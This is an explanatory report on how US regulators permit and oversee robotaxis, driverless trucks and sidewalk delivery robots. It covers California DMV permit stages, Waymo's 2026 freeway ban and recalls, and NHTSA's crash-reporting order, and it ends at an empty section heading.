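# Incident reporting and permitting for autonomous robots in public space

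## What are these robots, and who has power over them?

Driverless cars, driverless trucks and sidewalk delivery robots travel through public streets under the control of software. Passengers and customers accept a company's terms when they order a ride or a delivery, but the pedestrians who encounter these machines have agreed to nothing. Governments protect pedestrians mainly through operating permits, incident reporting requirements, and investigations after something has gone wrong. In the United States, the rules for machines on the road and machines on the sidewalk come from different sources because of how federal law defines a motor vehicle.

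### Cars, trucks and coolers on wheels

A robotaxi is a passenger car that carries paying riders with nobody at the wheel. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study for the transport department of Washington, D.C., lists Phoenix, San Francisco, Austin, Las Vegas, Atlanta and Los Angeles among the cities where robotaxis and other automated vehicles now run, and reports automated freight in Texas, Arizona and Arkansas. Waymo, a sister company of Google, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a paper for a legislative hearing. The cars carried no passenger on nearly half of those miles, so much of the time the people affected by how a car drove were mostly those around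 it.

A sidewalk delivery robot is a small, slow machine that carries goods on sidewalks and crosswalks. Many US laws call it a personal delivery device, or PDD. A typical one looks like a picnic cooler on six wheels. Starship's model weighs 44 pounds and has a top speed of 3.7 miles per hour, according to FindLaw's *Should Sidewalk Robots Have Legal Rights as Pedestrians?* The customer usually unlocks the lid with a phone app or a code. When these robots cause trouble, it is often just by getting in the way. At the end of August 2026, several Coco robots clogged a Chicago sidewalk. Coco said an error had rerouted them all at once as they left their station. ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) mentions no injury.

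In the table below, the figures for delivery robots come from the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center's *Sharing Spaces with Robots*, a guide for city planners from about 2021. The weight classes for road vehicles are California's and refer to a vehicle's maximum allowed weight when loaded.

| Machine | Weight | Usual speed | Where it travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk delivery robot | 50 to 200 lb empty, plus 20 to 100 lb of goods | 1.5 to 3.5 mph | Sidewalks and crosswalks |
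| Bike-lane delivery robot | Varies; one model carries up to 280 lb | 10 to 20 mph | Bike lanes and road edges |
| Robotaxi | Light class, up to 10,000 lb loaded | Speed of traffic | Streets in the company's service area |
| Driverless heavy truck | Over 10,000 lb loaded | Speed of traffic | Highways and freight routes |

The energy in a collision rises in proportion to mass and with the square of speed. At the same walking pace, a 4,000-pound car carries forty times the energy of a 100-pound robot. The robots that companies commonly run are well below the legal limits. The Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center found that most states cap sidewalk speed at around 10 mph. Weight caps range from 80 to 1,000 pounds, and several states don't count the cargo. A 1,000-pound robot at 10 mph would hit with about eighty times the energy of a 100-pound robot at 3.5 mph, though no single state necessarily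 allows both extremes. Most weight caps are near the bottom of the range. *US States That Have Legalized Personal Delivery Devices*, a 2020 survey, gives the usual limit as 80 to 120 pounds, but 500 to 550 in Virginia, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. It also lists a 6 mph speed limit in Washington State.

Suppose a robotaxi leaving a parking lot at walking pace brushes a pedestrian's sleeve, and on the next block a delivery robot does the same to someone else. Nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. Who hears about each incident depends partly on who or what was controlling the machine at the time, and partly on which body of law covers it.

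### Who is driving

Regulators and companies describe how a person and a road vehicle share the driving with a scale from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. The scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. At Level 2 the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the person in the driver's seat must watch the road throughout and remains the driver. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in some circumstances, such as a traffic jam, and the person must take over when it signals. At Level 4 nobody needs to stand ready, as long as the vehicle stays within set conditions. A Level 5 vehicle could drive without those conditions, but no company sells one.

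An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that can do the whole task of driving on a sustained basis, at least under set conditions. The term covers Levels 3 to 5 but not Level 2. The system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of places, speeds, weather and hours that engineers designed it for. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles with an ODD that usually covers part of a city. When a Level 4 system cannot go on, because of a fault or because conditions have moved outside the ODD, it should, without human help, bring the vehicle to a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition.

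SAE International assigns a level of driving automation according to the role the designers intended for the system, not how safely it drives, so a Level 4 car that drives badly is still a Level 4 car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety agency, also goes by intent in its crash-reporting order. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) counts a prototype as an automated driving system (ADS) if its maker intends it to be one, even when a safety operator is on board.

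The levels apply to motor vehicles on roads. Sidewalk robots use much the same equipment (cameras, lidar, radar, satellite positioning), but the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center found no standard way to classify them, by autonomy or anything else. As a result, a city official learns little from hearing that a delivery robot is "autonomous."

The official would also want to know how much of the work a person does remotely. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice while the automated driving system keeps driving. For example, a Level 4 car might stop for a large object in its lane, and a remote worker looks through the car's cameras, recognizes an empty bag, and clears the car to proceed. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time, which SAE International does not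 count as automation. California requires a communication link between a driverless vehicle and a remote operator, and a 2024 state law provides for that operator to be able to immobilize the vehicle.

Delivery robots rely on remote staff in a similar way. A worker often supervises the robot over live video and takes control when the software cannot resolve a situation. Some state laws require continuous monitoring or control, while others require only that someone be available to step in. The City of Los Angeles (2023) defines a personal delivery device as "automated or remotely piloted", so a robot that a person steers from an office for the whole trip needs the same city permit as one that finds its own way. The cause of the two brushed sleeves might therefore be a flaw in the software, a remote worker's mistake, or bad advice that the software followed. A report that records only the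 contact would not show which of these it was.

### Why the sidewalk robot is not a motor vehicle

The U.S. Code defines a motor vehicle as one driven or drawn by mechanical power and "manufactured primarily for use on public streets, roads, and highways". NHTSA's authority over a vehicle depends on whether it meets this definition. A robotaxi plainly does. A delivery robot has a motor and may cross streets all day, but its makers built it primarily for the sidewalk. The *Automated Delivery Vehicles and Devices Whitepaper* from AAMVA, the association of state officials who run motor-vehicle departments, concludes that a personal delivery device is neither a motor vehicle nor a low-speed vehicle, and most states agree.

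NHTSA applied its test for motor vehicles to a similar case in 2001, when a company called DEKA asked about battery-powered, self-balancing devices that would carry a person along sidewalks at less than 20 mph. NHTSA replied that it first looks at whether a state could license the product for road use. If not, it looks at whether a substantial number of people use the product on roads anyway. DEKA had not yet sold any, so the agency compared the devices with motorized wheelchairs, which it does not regulate, and concluded that they would not be motor vehicles. It said it would reconsider if people used them differently.

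Those devices carried people, so the letter doesn't settle the question for delivery robots. Its reasoning still applies fairly well to a small robot at walking speed, but less well to faster ones. Many states let delivery robots use the edge of the road at up to 20 mph, and a robot that spent most of its working day there would be hard to describe as a sidewalk product. The Nuro R2 is a driverless delivery vehicle that runs in ordinary traffic. It carries groceries like a sidewalk robot, but it counts as a motor vehicle, and Nuro needed a federal exemption to put it on the road.

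### Approving, permitting, investigating

Approving a product, permitting an operation and investigating an event are separate jobs, and in the United States different bodies do them. People arguing about driverless cars often confuse these jobs, for example when they ask how the government could have approved a robotaxi that blocked a fire engine.

The United States has hardly any product approval for cars. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors, seat belts and airbags. Manufacturers decide whether their own vehicles comply and certify that they do, as NHTSA explained in a letter about an imported vehicle. The standards mostly assume a human driver, and none of them measures how well an ADS drives. In 2026 the agency was still working toward the "first-ever AV performance standards" through a three-year, $5 million consortium,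 according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Most robotaxis so far have kept the steering wheel and pedals, and so comply with the existing standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). The federal government does not have to assess how well they drive before they carry the public.

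A company that wants to leave out equipment the federal standards require must first get a temporary exemption from NHTSA. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, received one in 2026 for up to 2,500 vehicles a year over two years. Sidewalk robots have no federal standards to meet. State laws limit their weight and speed and require working brakes. When the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center wrote its guide, no specific standard governed the robots' design, although one already existed for machines that move goods inside warehouses, among trained staff.

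States grant permission to operate. By February 2026, 43 of them had passed laws on automated vehicles, by the Congressional Research Service's count, and the laws vary a good deal. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing a driverless vehicle and for deploying one as a public service. Texas, which long required less, now also requires permits for fully autonomous vehicles, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *2025 Autonomous Vehicles Federal Policy Wrapped* (2025). Cities manage the curb and the street, but a number of states forbid them to regulate automated vehicles directly. Congress has considered the SELF DRIVE Act, which would override state and local bans on driverless passenger vehicles, but in its *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* in the summer of 2026, the Eno Center judged the bill unlikely to pass in the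 current session.

For sidewalk robots, the city usually matters more than the state. State law defines the device and where it may go. The New Hampshire General Court's *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers*, for example, gives the robot a pedestrian's rights and duties on the sidewalk but requires it to yield to pedestrians. Local governments do most of the regulation and enforcement. In Los Angeles, the city's transport department issues permits and can suspend or revoke them or cut the number of robots if a company breaks the rules. But according to FindLaw, Amazon and FedEx lobbied state legislatures, with some success, for laws that would allow bigger, faster robots and stop cities from writing their own rules.

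NHTSA is the main investigator of road vehicles. It looks for safety defects and can require a recall, which for a driverless vehicle usually means a software update. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency, chooses which crashes to study and can only make recommendations. State and local police deal with traffic violations. Sidewalk robots fall outside NHTSA's power over motor-vehicle defects, so the work goes to local bodies. In Los Angeles, the transport department, the police and the Bureau of Street Services may all enforce the sidewalk rules, but none of them specializes in finding out why a machine's software failed.

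Other countries divide these jobs differently. In much of Europe, a public authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it.

### Who hears of the brushed sleeve

The company that runs the robotaxi may learn of the contact from its own sensors, from the pedestrian, or not at all. NHTSA probably won't learn of it. Its Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report certain crashes, counts a contact as a crash only if it causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death, so a harmless brush doesn't qualify. If the pedestrian later complains of a bruised elbow, the contact becomes reportable, and the company has five days from hearing of the complaint to report it.

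The order does not cover the delivery robot. If the contact were worse and each pedestrian fell and broke a wrist, the robotaxi company would have to report it to NHTSA within five days, but the delivery company would not have to report to NHTSA. Whether city hall learned of the delivery robot's collision would depend on the terms of the city's permit, or on the injured person knowing whom to call.

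## How does a company get a permit for driverless vehicles in the United States, and how can it lose it?

In California, a company needs three permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run a driverless taxi service: one to test with a driver, one to test without a driver, and one to deploy. It also needs a passenger-service permit from another agency before it can charge fares. On April 28, 2026, the DMV revised its rules. They now set a minimum test mileage for each stage and let the DMV restrict a company's permit without revoking it. Less than three weeks later, Waymo's robotaxis drove into freeway construction zones, and events during the rest of the year showed how the new powers work. Texas and Arizona require much less before a driverless car goes on the road, and Congress has considered limiting what states can do.

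### From a test driver to an empty seat

A company must first test its vehicle on closed ground, in conditions that simulate, as closely as is practical, each operational design domain (ODD) it wants to use on public roads. It must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages. Then it can apply to test on public roads with a trained driver, who watches the road and must be able to take over immediately. Members of the public may ride along at this stage, but under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* the company can't charge them.

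A company can't avoid the permits by calling its product something other than an automated driving system (ADS). The DMV may consider demonstrations, other regulators' reports and even press coverage when deciding whether a car has one.

In California, every application for a new permit must describe a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the automated driving system (ADS) does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The company submits a description of the evidence and keeps the full file, because the DMV accepted that the file could be long and highly technical. There is no single safety standard for an ADS to meet. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, a company must instead state which standards and methods it applied. The DMV can ask outside experts to review the argument but doesn't have to, so the review depends heavily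 on how well its own staff can judge the argument.

Before it can test without a driver, the company must log 50,000 autonomous miles with one, spread across the whole operational design domain (ODD). It reports that mileage to the DMV, along with the past year's collisions, system failures and hard-braking events. The system has to be Level 4 or 5. The company also needs a link to remote staff and a published plan for how police and firefighters should deal with the car. Since July 2026 it has also needed an emergency phone line that remote staff answer within 30 seconds. If an emergency official declares an area off limits, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. It must notify local authorities in writing of the roads, dates and hours of its tests, but doesn't need their agreement.

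To qualify for deployment, a company must test for another 50,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, it must also certify that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside its ODD. The vehicle must carry a recorder that saves sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep that data for three years. The DMV approves a complete application if the testing has satisfied it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". The legal blog Inside Global Tech notes that the rules don't define that phrase, which gives the DMV a great deal of discretion. Testing permits run for two years at a time, but a deployment permit lasts until the company surrenders it or the DMV suspends or revokes it.

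The minimum mileage depends on the vehicle:

| Vehicle | With a driver, before driverless testing | Without a driver, before deployment | To expand an approved service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed (top speed 20 to 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Light (up to 10,000 lb loaded) | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Heavy truck (over 10,000 lb loaded) | 500,000, at least 100,000 of them in California | 500,000, at least 100,000 of them in California | 250,000, at least 50,000 of them in California |

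The last column applies when a company wants to operate on a new type of road, in a new area or during different hours, or to drive more than 15 mph faster than its permit allows.

Until April 2026, California barred driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds. A company now needs a million test miles before it can deploy driverless trucks. Most of those miles can come from other states if the company submits the same reports that California requires for in-state miles. Driverless trucks still can't carry bulk liquids or do household moves, and they can't use local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less unless the road is on a direct route between places such as depots and distribution centers.

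The light-vehicle thresholds are low for a large operator. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, or about 61,000 a day, which is more than the 50,000-mile minimum. The thresholds can keep a company with an immature system from putting empty cars on the street, but they are too low to reveal a failure that happens once in several hundred thousand miles. Waymo had driven on California freeways for years before it offered the public rides there, and that experience didn't prevent what happened in 2026.

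### Permission to charge a fare

A DMV permit doesn't replace any other permit a company needs. A robotaxi service, for example, also needs one from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger carriers. In November 2025 the DMV greatly enlarged the area where Waymo may operate. Waymo's planned San Diego service still had to wait for the commission's approval, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

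Cities have raised objections with the commission. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the commission to reject Waymo's request to serve the whole city commercially, citing 911 calls about cars that blocked traffic or drove erratically. Seven months later the commission allowed Cruise, a robotaxi company funded by General Motors, to operate commercially around the clock.

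Few companies reach deployment. By June 2026, 36 companies held a permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58. Six had received a permit to test without a driver, and three had received a permit for driverless deployment, according to the California State Assembly.

### Suspension or nothing

Under the rules the DMV adopted in 2018, it could penalize a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. It acted against only two companies. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a center divider and a traffic sign after its ADS shut down because of a tiny rounding error. The DMV quickly revoked the company's permit, although Pony.ai fixed the code immediately and the federal recall covered only three vehicles.

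Cruise was a harder case because it had many more cars and was carrying the public. Within days of the commission's decision in August 2023, its cars blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a fire truck. The DMV did not want to remove the whole service, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. Had Cruise refused, the DMV would have had to choose between a full suspension and letting every car carry on. (Cruise lost its permit two months later, after a much worse crash.)

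A regulator whose only penalty is severe will tend to delay using it, and companies can anticipate this. A full suspension is also a poor fit for a problem limited to fog, freeways or one downtown district, because it stops service in places where the cars cause no trouble.

The deployment rules that the California DMV adopted in 2026 let it reduce the number of vehicles a company runs, shrink the area they cover, or bar them from certain types of road, weather or hours. It can also require the company to put a person back in the vehicle. The DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), also lists speed limits among the new tools. The DMV gets more evidence to act on from new data reports and from notices that police can issue when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

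The DMV must give 30 days' written notice for most violations, but it can act immediately if, for example, a company misrepresented safety information or its vehicles pose an "imminent hazard". The rules define this hazard as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the DMV waits for an investigation to finish. The company can request a hearing within five days, and the DMV must provide one within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director or a DMV employee runs the hearing.

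To get a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has fixed the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but it has no deadline for deciding.

In California, an open federal recall of the automated driving system (ADS) is also grounds for immediately suspending the vehicles it covers. A software recall often covers an entire fleet, so a company that reports a defect to NHTSA can give the state legal grounds to stop all of its cars. The company must also send the DMV a copy of the defect report on the same day. If the DMV used this power routinely, it would punish companies for reporting defects openly, which recalls depend on.

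### Waymo's year on the freeway

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. The risks are greater there than on city streets because a car at 60 mph has four times the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph, and road crews often work a few feet from moving traffic with only cones for protection.

On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones. Waymo paused its freeway rides that month, and a DMV spokesman later referred to "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after those incidents, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). In June the company filed a federal recall of nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). Some of the cars had driven past signs marking a closed ramp, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway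 construction zones*. Waymo's filing described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones, so the May incidents were part of a pattern.

Waymo returned to the freeways later in the year, and the problem came back. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the next incident was on November 5, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The following day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them to slow or clear the road. Video shows an officer swerving in front of the robotaxi to slow it down.

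On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, citing an imminent hazard to public safety. The order covers both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still drive on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, and told reporters it would. In practice the DMV moved Waymo's freeway driving back to the first stage of the permit process but let its city street service continue. Under the 2018 rules the DMV would have had to suspend the whole service or ask Waymo to leave the freeways voluntarily.

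Waymo argued that the incidents were "largely isolated" and that there had been no collisions or injuries on Route 101. In earlier disputes, it has also claimed 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that figure is right, a fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still have a recurring fault that endangers road workers. The DMV based its case on how often the cars entered closed lanes after a recall that was meant to prevent this.

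The order became public only on November 17, six days after it took effect. If the DMV restricts a company's permit, the deployment rules require the company to notify the owners of the affected vehicles. That makes sense for cars sold to private buyers, but a robotaxi company generally runs its own fleet, so the rule does little to inform passengers or road crews.

By then Waymo had stopped driverless freeway trips across the country. It had been running them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo had 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, though other reports say 15. California's order did not apply in Arizona, Florida or Texas. Waymo said it had restricted freeway driving there to "evaluate our performance", according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans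 Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

Waymo filed two more federal recalls on November 19, eight days after the state's order. Both cover all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerns cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police were directing traffic by hand. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes and notes that the federal filing contained no final remedy, so the cars were staying off freeways for the time being. Waymo had reportedly already sent out an update for the hand-signal fault, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

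These recalls gave the DMV grounds to suspend Waymo's entire California fleet. No suspension was reported through the end of November, and the freeway restriction already dealt with the more dangerous of the two faults.

To return, Waymo must show that its driverless system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timetable for its review. A company adding freeways to its deployment permit for the first time must log 25,000 test miles and update its safety case, but one that lost freeway access because of a hazard must submit data that satisfies the DMV, with no minimum mileage set by the rules. Since Waymo's cars had already returned once and failed in the same way, it would be sensible for the DMV to require a fixed amount of supervised driving through real work zones before they return again.

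### Texas and Arizona

Texas and Arizona rely mainly on what the company certifies. Texas had no state permit for driverless vehicles until its legislature passed Senate Bill 2807 in 2025. The law took effect on September 1, 2025, but companies didn't need authorization until May 28, 2026, after the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles had written its rules. The law covers companies that carry passengers or goods commercially with no human driver. The company certifies that the vehicle can obey traffic laws, has a recording device and insurance, and can reach a minimal risk condition if the automated driving system fails. The company also gives the state a plan for first responders. Texas sets no minimum test mileage and does not require a safety case. The department can suspend, revoke or restrict an authorization if a vehicle endangers the public.

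Arizona requires even less. Under a 2021 law, a company that wants to run driverless vehicles must send the state a written statement that the vehicles meet conditions much like those in Texas, along with a plan for dealing with the police. A robotaxi company also needs a ride-hailing permit before it can charge passengers.

Lighter rules have attracted business, most clearly in trucking. According to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, California lost considerable ground to states like Texas and Arizona, which already had rules for testing and deployment while California barred driverless heavy trucks. The lost business reflects the ban's economic effect and doesn't show that the trucks were safe enough to allow.

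California, Texas and Arizona can all step in after a hazard appears, but California starts with far more information about the company. By the time Waymo's cars entered the closure near Burlingame, the DMV had already dealt with the company over the same fault in May. In Phoenix, Austin and Miami, Waymo itself decided to take its cars off the freeways.

### One national rule or fifty

Where a federal safety standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, federal law already bars states from setting a different standard for it. No federal standard covers how an ADS drives, so this rule doesn't affect California's permits. The SELF DRIVE Act would go further by overriding state and local bans, but in the summer of 2026 the Eno Center for Transportation doubted it would pass. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

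One argument for a national rule is cost. A company that works in 15 metropolitan areas has to satisfy different officials in each state, and a truck on an interstate route may need permission from several states for a single trip. This is hardest for small companies, which have fewer staff to handle the paperwork. Safety is a stronger argument, as Waymo's problems on freeways show. The November recalls covered the whole fleet because all the cars shared the faulty software. Road workers in Phoenix and Burlingame faced the same risk, but the California order protected only those in Burlingame. A national regulator with the DMV's powers could have taken the cars off freeways everywhere at once.

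The main objection to replacing state permits with a federal one is that no federal regulator issues them. NHTSA doesn't grant operating permits, and its main tool is the recall. Waymo's June recall did not keep its cars out of closed lanes, and the November recalls came after California had acted. A law that removed state permits before a federal permit existed would leave the public relying on recalls and the company's own judgment. State permits also allow experiments. California can test whether graded restrictions work while Texas tests whether certification is enough, and Congress could later copy whichever does better.

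The case for a national rule depends heavily on what would replace the state permits. A federal permit with a safety case, supervised test miles and the power to restrict a fleet by road type would improve on the present arrangement, at least in the states that now require little. A law that only struck down state bans would do much less, and courts might have to settle whether a restriction like the one on Waymo counts as a ban.

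## Which crashes must be reported to the US government?

Before 2021, NHTSA had no reliable way to learn about crashes that happened while software was driving. Some manufacturers had to file early-warning reports, but these were quarterly and covered only a limited set of deaths and injuries in which someone had alleged a defect. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the reports also didn't identify which vehicles had automated driving. NHTSA issued the Standing General Order (SGO) in June 2021 to collect this information. It applies to vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS) and, less strictly, to cars with Level 2 driver assistance, where the person behind the wheel is still the driver.

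The agency uses the reports to look for defects. It doesn't collect the miles each fleet drove, so the reports alone can't yield a crash rate.

### Does the company owe a report?

The current version of the order took effect on June 16, 2025. Under it, a company can tell whether it must report a crash by answering five questions.

1. Has NHTSA served the company with the order? Only companies on the order's service list have to report. In May 2026 the list held 106 names, among them carmakers, robotaxi operators, software developers and parts suppliers such as Bosch. Car owners, independent dealers and government bodies have no duty to report.
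2. Did a crash happen on a publicly accessible road in the United States? The brushed sleeve wasn't a crash, because an impact counts only if it causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The company's own vehicle doesn't have to touch anything. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and two cars behind it collide, the robotaxi counts as involved when its braking contributed to the collision, or when somebody alleges that it did.
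3. Was the system on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash was over? A failed attempt to switch it on counts too. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the 30 seconds allow for the time it takes to pass control between car and person, and for confusion about which of them is driving. The window also keeps a company from leaving out a crash because the software handed back control a second before impact.
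4. Has the company received notice? Notice means information of any kind from any source, such as the vehicle's own data, a news story, a lawsuit or a customer's phone call. An allegation is enough, even if the company hasn't checked it. Deadlines run from the notice, so a company that hears of a crash a month late can still report it on time.
5. How serious was the crash? The answer decides whether the company has five days, has until the middle of the next month, or owes nothing.

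A crash involving an ADS vehicle must be reported within five calendar days if someone dies, someone is taken to a hospital for treatment, a vulnerable road user is struck, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle is towed away. The rule for Level 2 cars is the same except that a tow-away doesn't count. These outcomes count no matter which person or vehicle in the crash they happen to. If a robotaxi clips a van and the van is towed away, the robotaxi company must report the crash within five days. A vulnerable road user is any person who isn't in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, so the term covers a motorcyclist or a farmer on a tractor as well as pedestrians and wheelchair users.

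Less serious crashes go into a monthly report, due on the 15th of the month after the company learns of them. This report covers only ADS vehicles. The company must report a crash if it expects more than $1,000 of property damage. If it expects less, it must still report the crash if its vehicle was the only one involved or hit another vehicle or an object. The crashes it doesn't have to report are mostly minor ones in which another driver hits a robotaxi.

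Some crashes that injure people also need no report. Suppose a driver bumps a stopped robotaxi from behind, does $600 of damage, and leaves the passenger with a sore neck. The passenger sees a family doctor a week later. The company owes no report because nobody went to a hospital, the robotaxi didn't hit the other car, and the damage is under $1,000. In its 2026 notice, NHTSA assured commenters that crashes of this kind remain reportable "when there is an injury or airbag deployment", but under the order's text, an injury to somebody inside a car counts only if that person is taken to a hospital.

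A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. NHTSA can also refer the matter to the Department of Justice, which can sue to compel an answer. The duty to report lasts three years from the date of the latest amendment, so it ends on April 24, 2028, unless NHTSA renews it.

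### Four cases

A robotaxi turning right touches a cyclist's handlebar, and the cyclist wobbles but rides on unhurt. The order does not count this as a crash if nothing was damaged, even though the car struck a vulnerable road user. If the contact scratched the bicycle, or the cyclist says it did, the event becomes a crash, and it must be reported within five days because of who was struck. A scratch can therefore decide whether the order requires its most urgent report or none at all, even though the car made the same mistake.

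If a robotaxi scrapes a gate while pulling into a public street and does $200 of damage, the company must include the crash in its next monthly report, because the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved. The carmaker would not have to report the same crash if a driver had been using Level 2 assistance.

In the third case, a driver using Level 2 assistance drifts into a guardrail, and the car has to be towed. The air bags don't deploy and nobody goes to a hospital. The carmaker doesn't have to report this crash, even though it was far worse than the scraped gate. If an ADS had been driving, the company would have had five days to report it.

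Finally, a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus that has its lights flashing while children are crossing. The robotaxi touches nobody, and no other vehicle crashes as a result. The company does not have to report this, however close the children were. NHTSA can still investigate, because the order allows it to consider incidents without a crash, but it has to hear about the event from somebody else, such as a parent or a school district.

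### Why a sidewalk robot probably isn't covered

The order defines a motor vehicle much as federal law does, by whether its maker intends it primarily for public roads, so it probably doesn't cover sidewalk delivery robots. The definition includes prototypes, so a company can't exempt delivery vehicles built for the road by calling them experimental.

The service list also limits which crashes must be reported. Starship, Serve Robotics and Coco, three of the best-known sidewalk robot companies, aren't on it. Avride, which runs both robots and driverless cars, is on the list, but the order covers only its cars. Refraction AI, also listed, is a harder case. It became known for a three-wheeled delivery robot that travels in bike lanes and along the edge of the road. That robot is more plausibly a motor vehicle, which may be why NHTSA named the company.

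If a robotaxi hits a delivery robot in a crosswalk and cracks the robot's lid, the robotaxi company must report the crash because its vehicle struck and damaged an object. A monthly report is enough, because the robot isn't a person and so doesn't count as a vulnerable road user.

### What changed in 2023 and 2025

In August 2021, NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) only moved the filing process to a new website. The original order required a report within one day for a tow-away or an air bag deployment, as it did for a death. Companies objected that they sometimes had a vehicle towed for reasons unrelated to the crash's severity. An amendment that took effect in May 2023 gave them five days for these crashes if nobody went to a hospital and no vulnerable road user was involved. Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS-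 and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, call this the most significant change for ADS companies and one that the industry had wanted from early on. The same amendment added the rule about failed attempts to engage the system and made explicit that a carmaker must report crashes of its vehicles even when somebody else operates them.

The 2025 amendment cut much more. Reuters reported in late 2024 that one of Donald Trump's transition teams had recommended abolishing the order, but NHTSA kept its basic structure and loosened several requirements. The table compares NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) with the version now in force.

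| Event | Under the 2023 version | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi knocks down a cyclist, who is bruised | One day, plus an update on the tenth day | Five days |
| A cyclist swerves, a robotaxi brakes, and a car rear-ends it; nobody touches the cyclist | One day, if someone alleges that the cyclist contributed | Monthly if damage exceeds $1,000 and there is no tow, air bag or hospital trip; otherwise five days or no report |
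| A robotaxi scrapes a gate | Monthly | Monthly |
| Another car bumps a stopped robotaxi and does $500 of damage | Monthly | No report |
| A Level 2 car needs a tow; no air bag, no hospital trip | Five days | No report |
| A robotaxi passes a school bus without contact | No report | No report |

NHTSA's reasons for lengthening the deadline for reporting deaths and injuries are fairly good. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet the old one-day deadline, while the agency often took several days to follow up. NHTSA also noted that most companies contact it directly after a notable crash. That last reason is weaker because this contact is voluntary, so NHTSA can't fine a company for skipping it as it can for missing a deadline in the order.

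The new wording on vulnerable road users may lose more information than the four extra days allowed for reporting. Until 2025, a crash had to be reported on the fastest track if a pedestrian or cyclist had influenced it at all. Now their involvement counts only if a vehicle strikes them. If a robotaxi reacts badly to a cyclist and a following driver crashes as a result, the report may come a month later or not at all.

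NHTSA also dropped some paperwork that gave it little information. Companies no longer file a monthly form to confirm that they have nothing to report. When two listed companies share responsibility for a vehicle, as a carmaker and a software developer often do, usually only one of them has to report. Duplicate reports had sometimes confused agency staff, who couldn't immediately tell that they already knew about the crash.

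### Too many reports, or too few?

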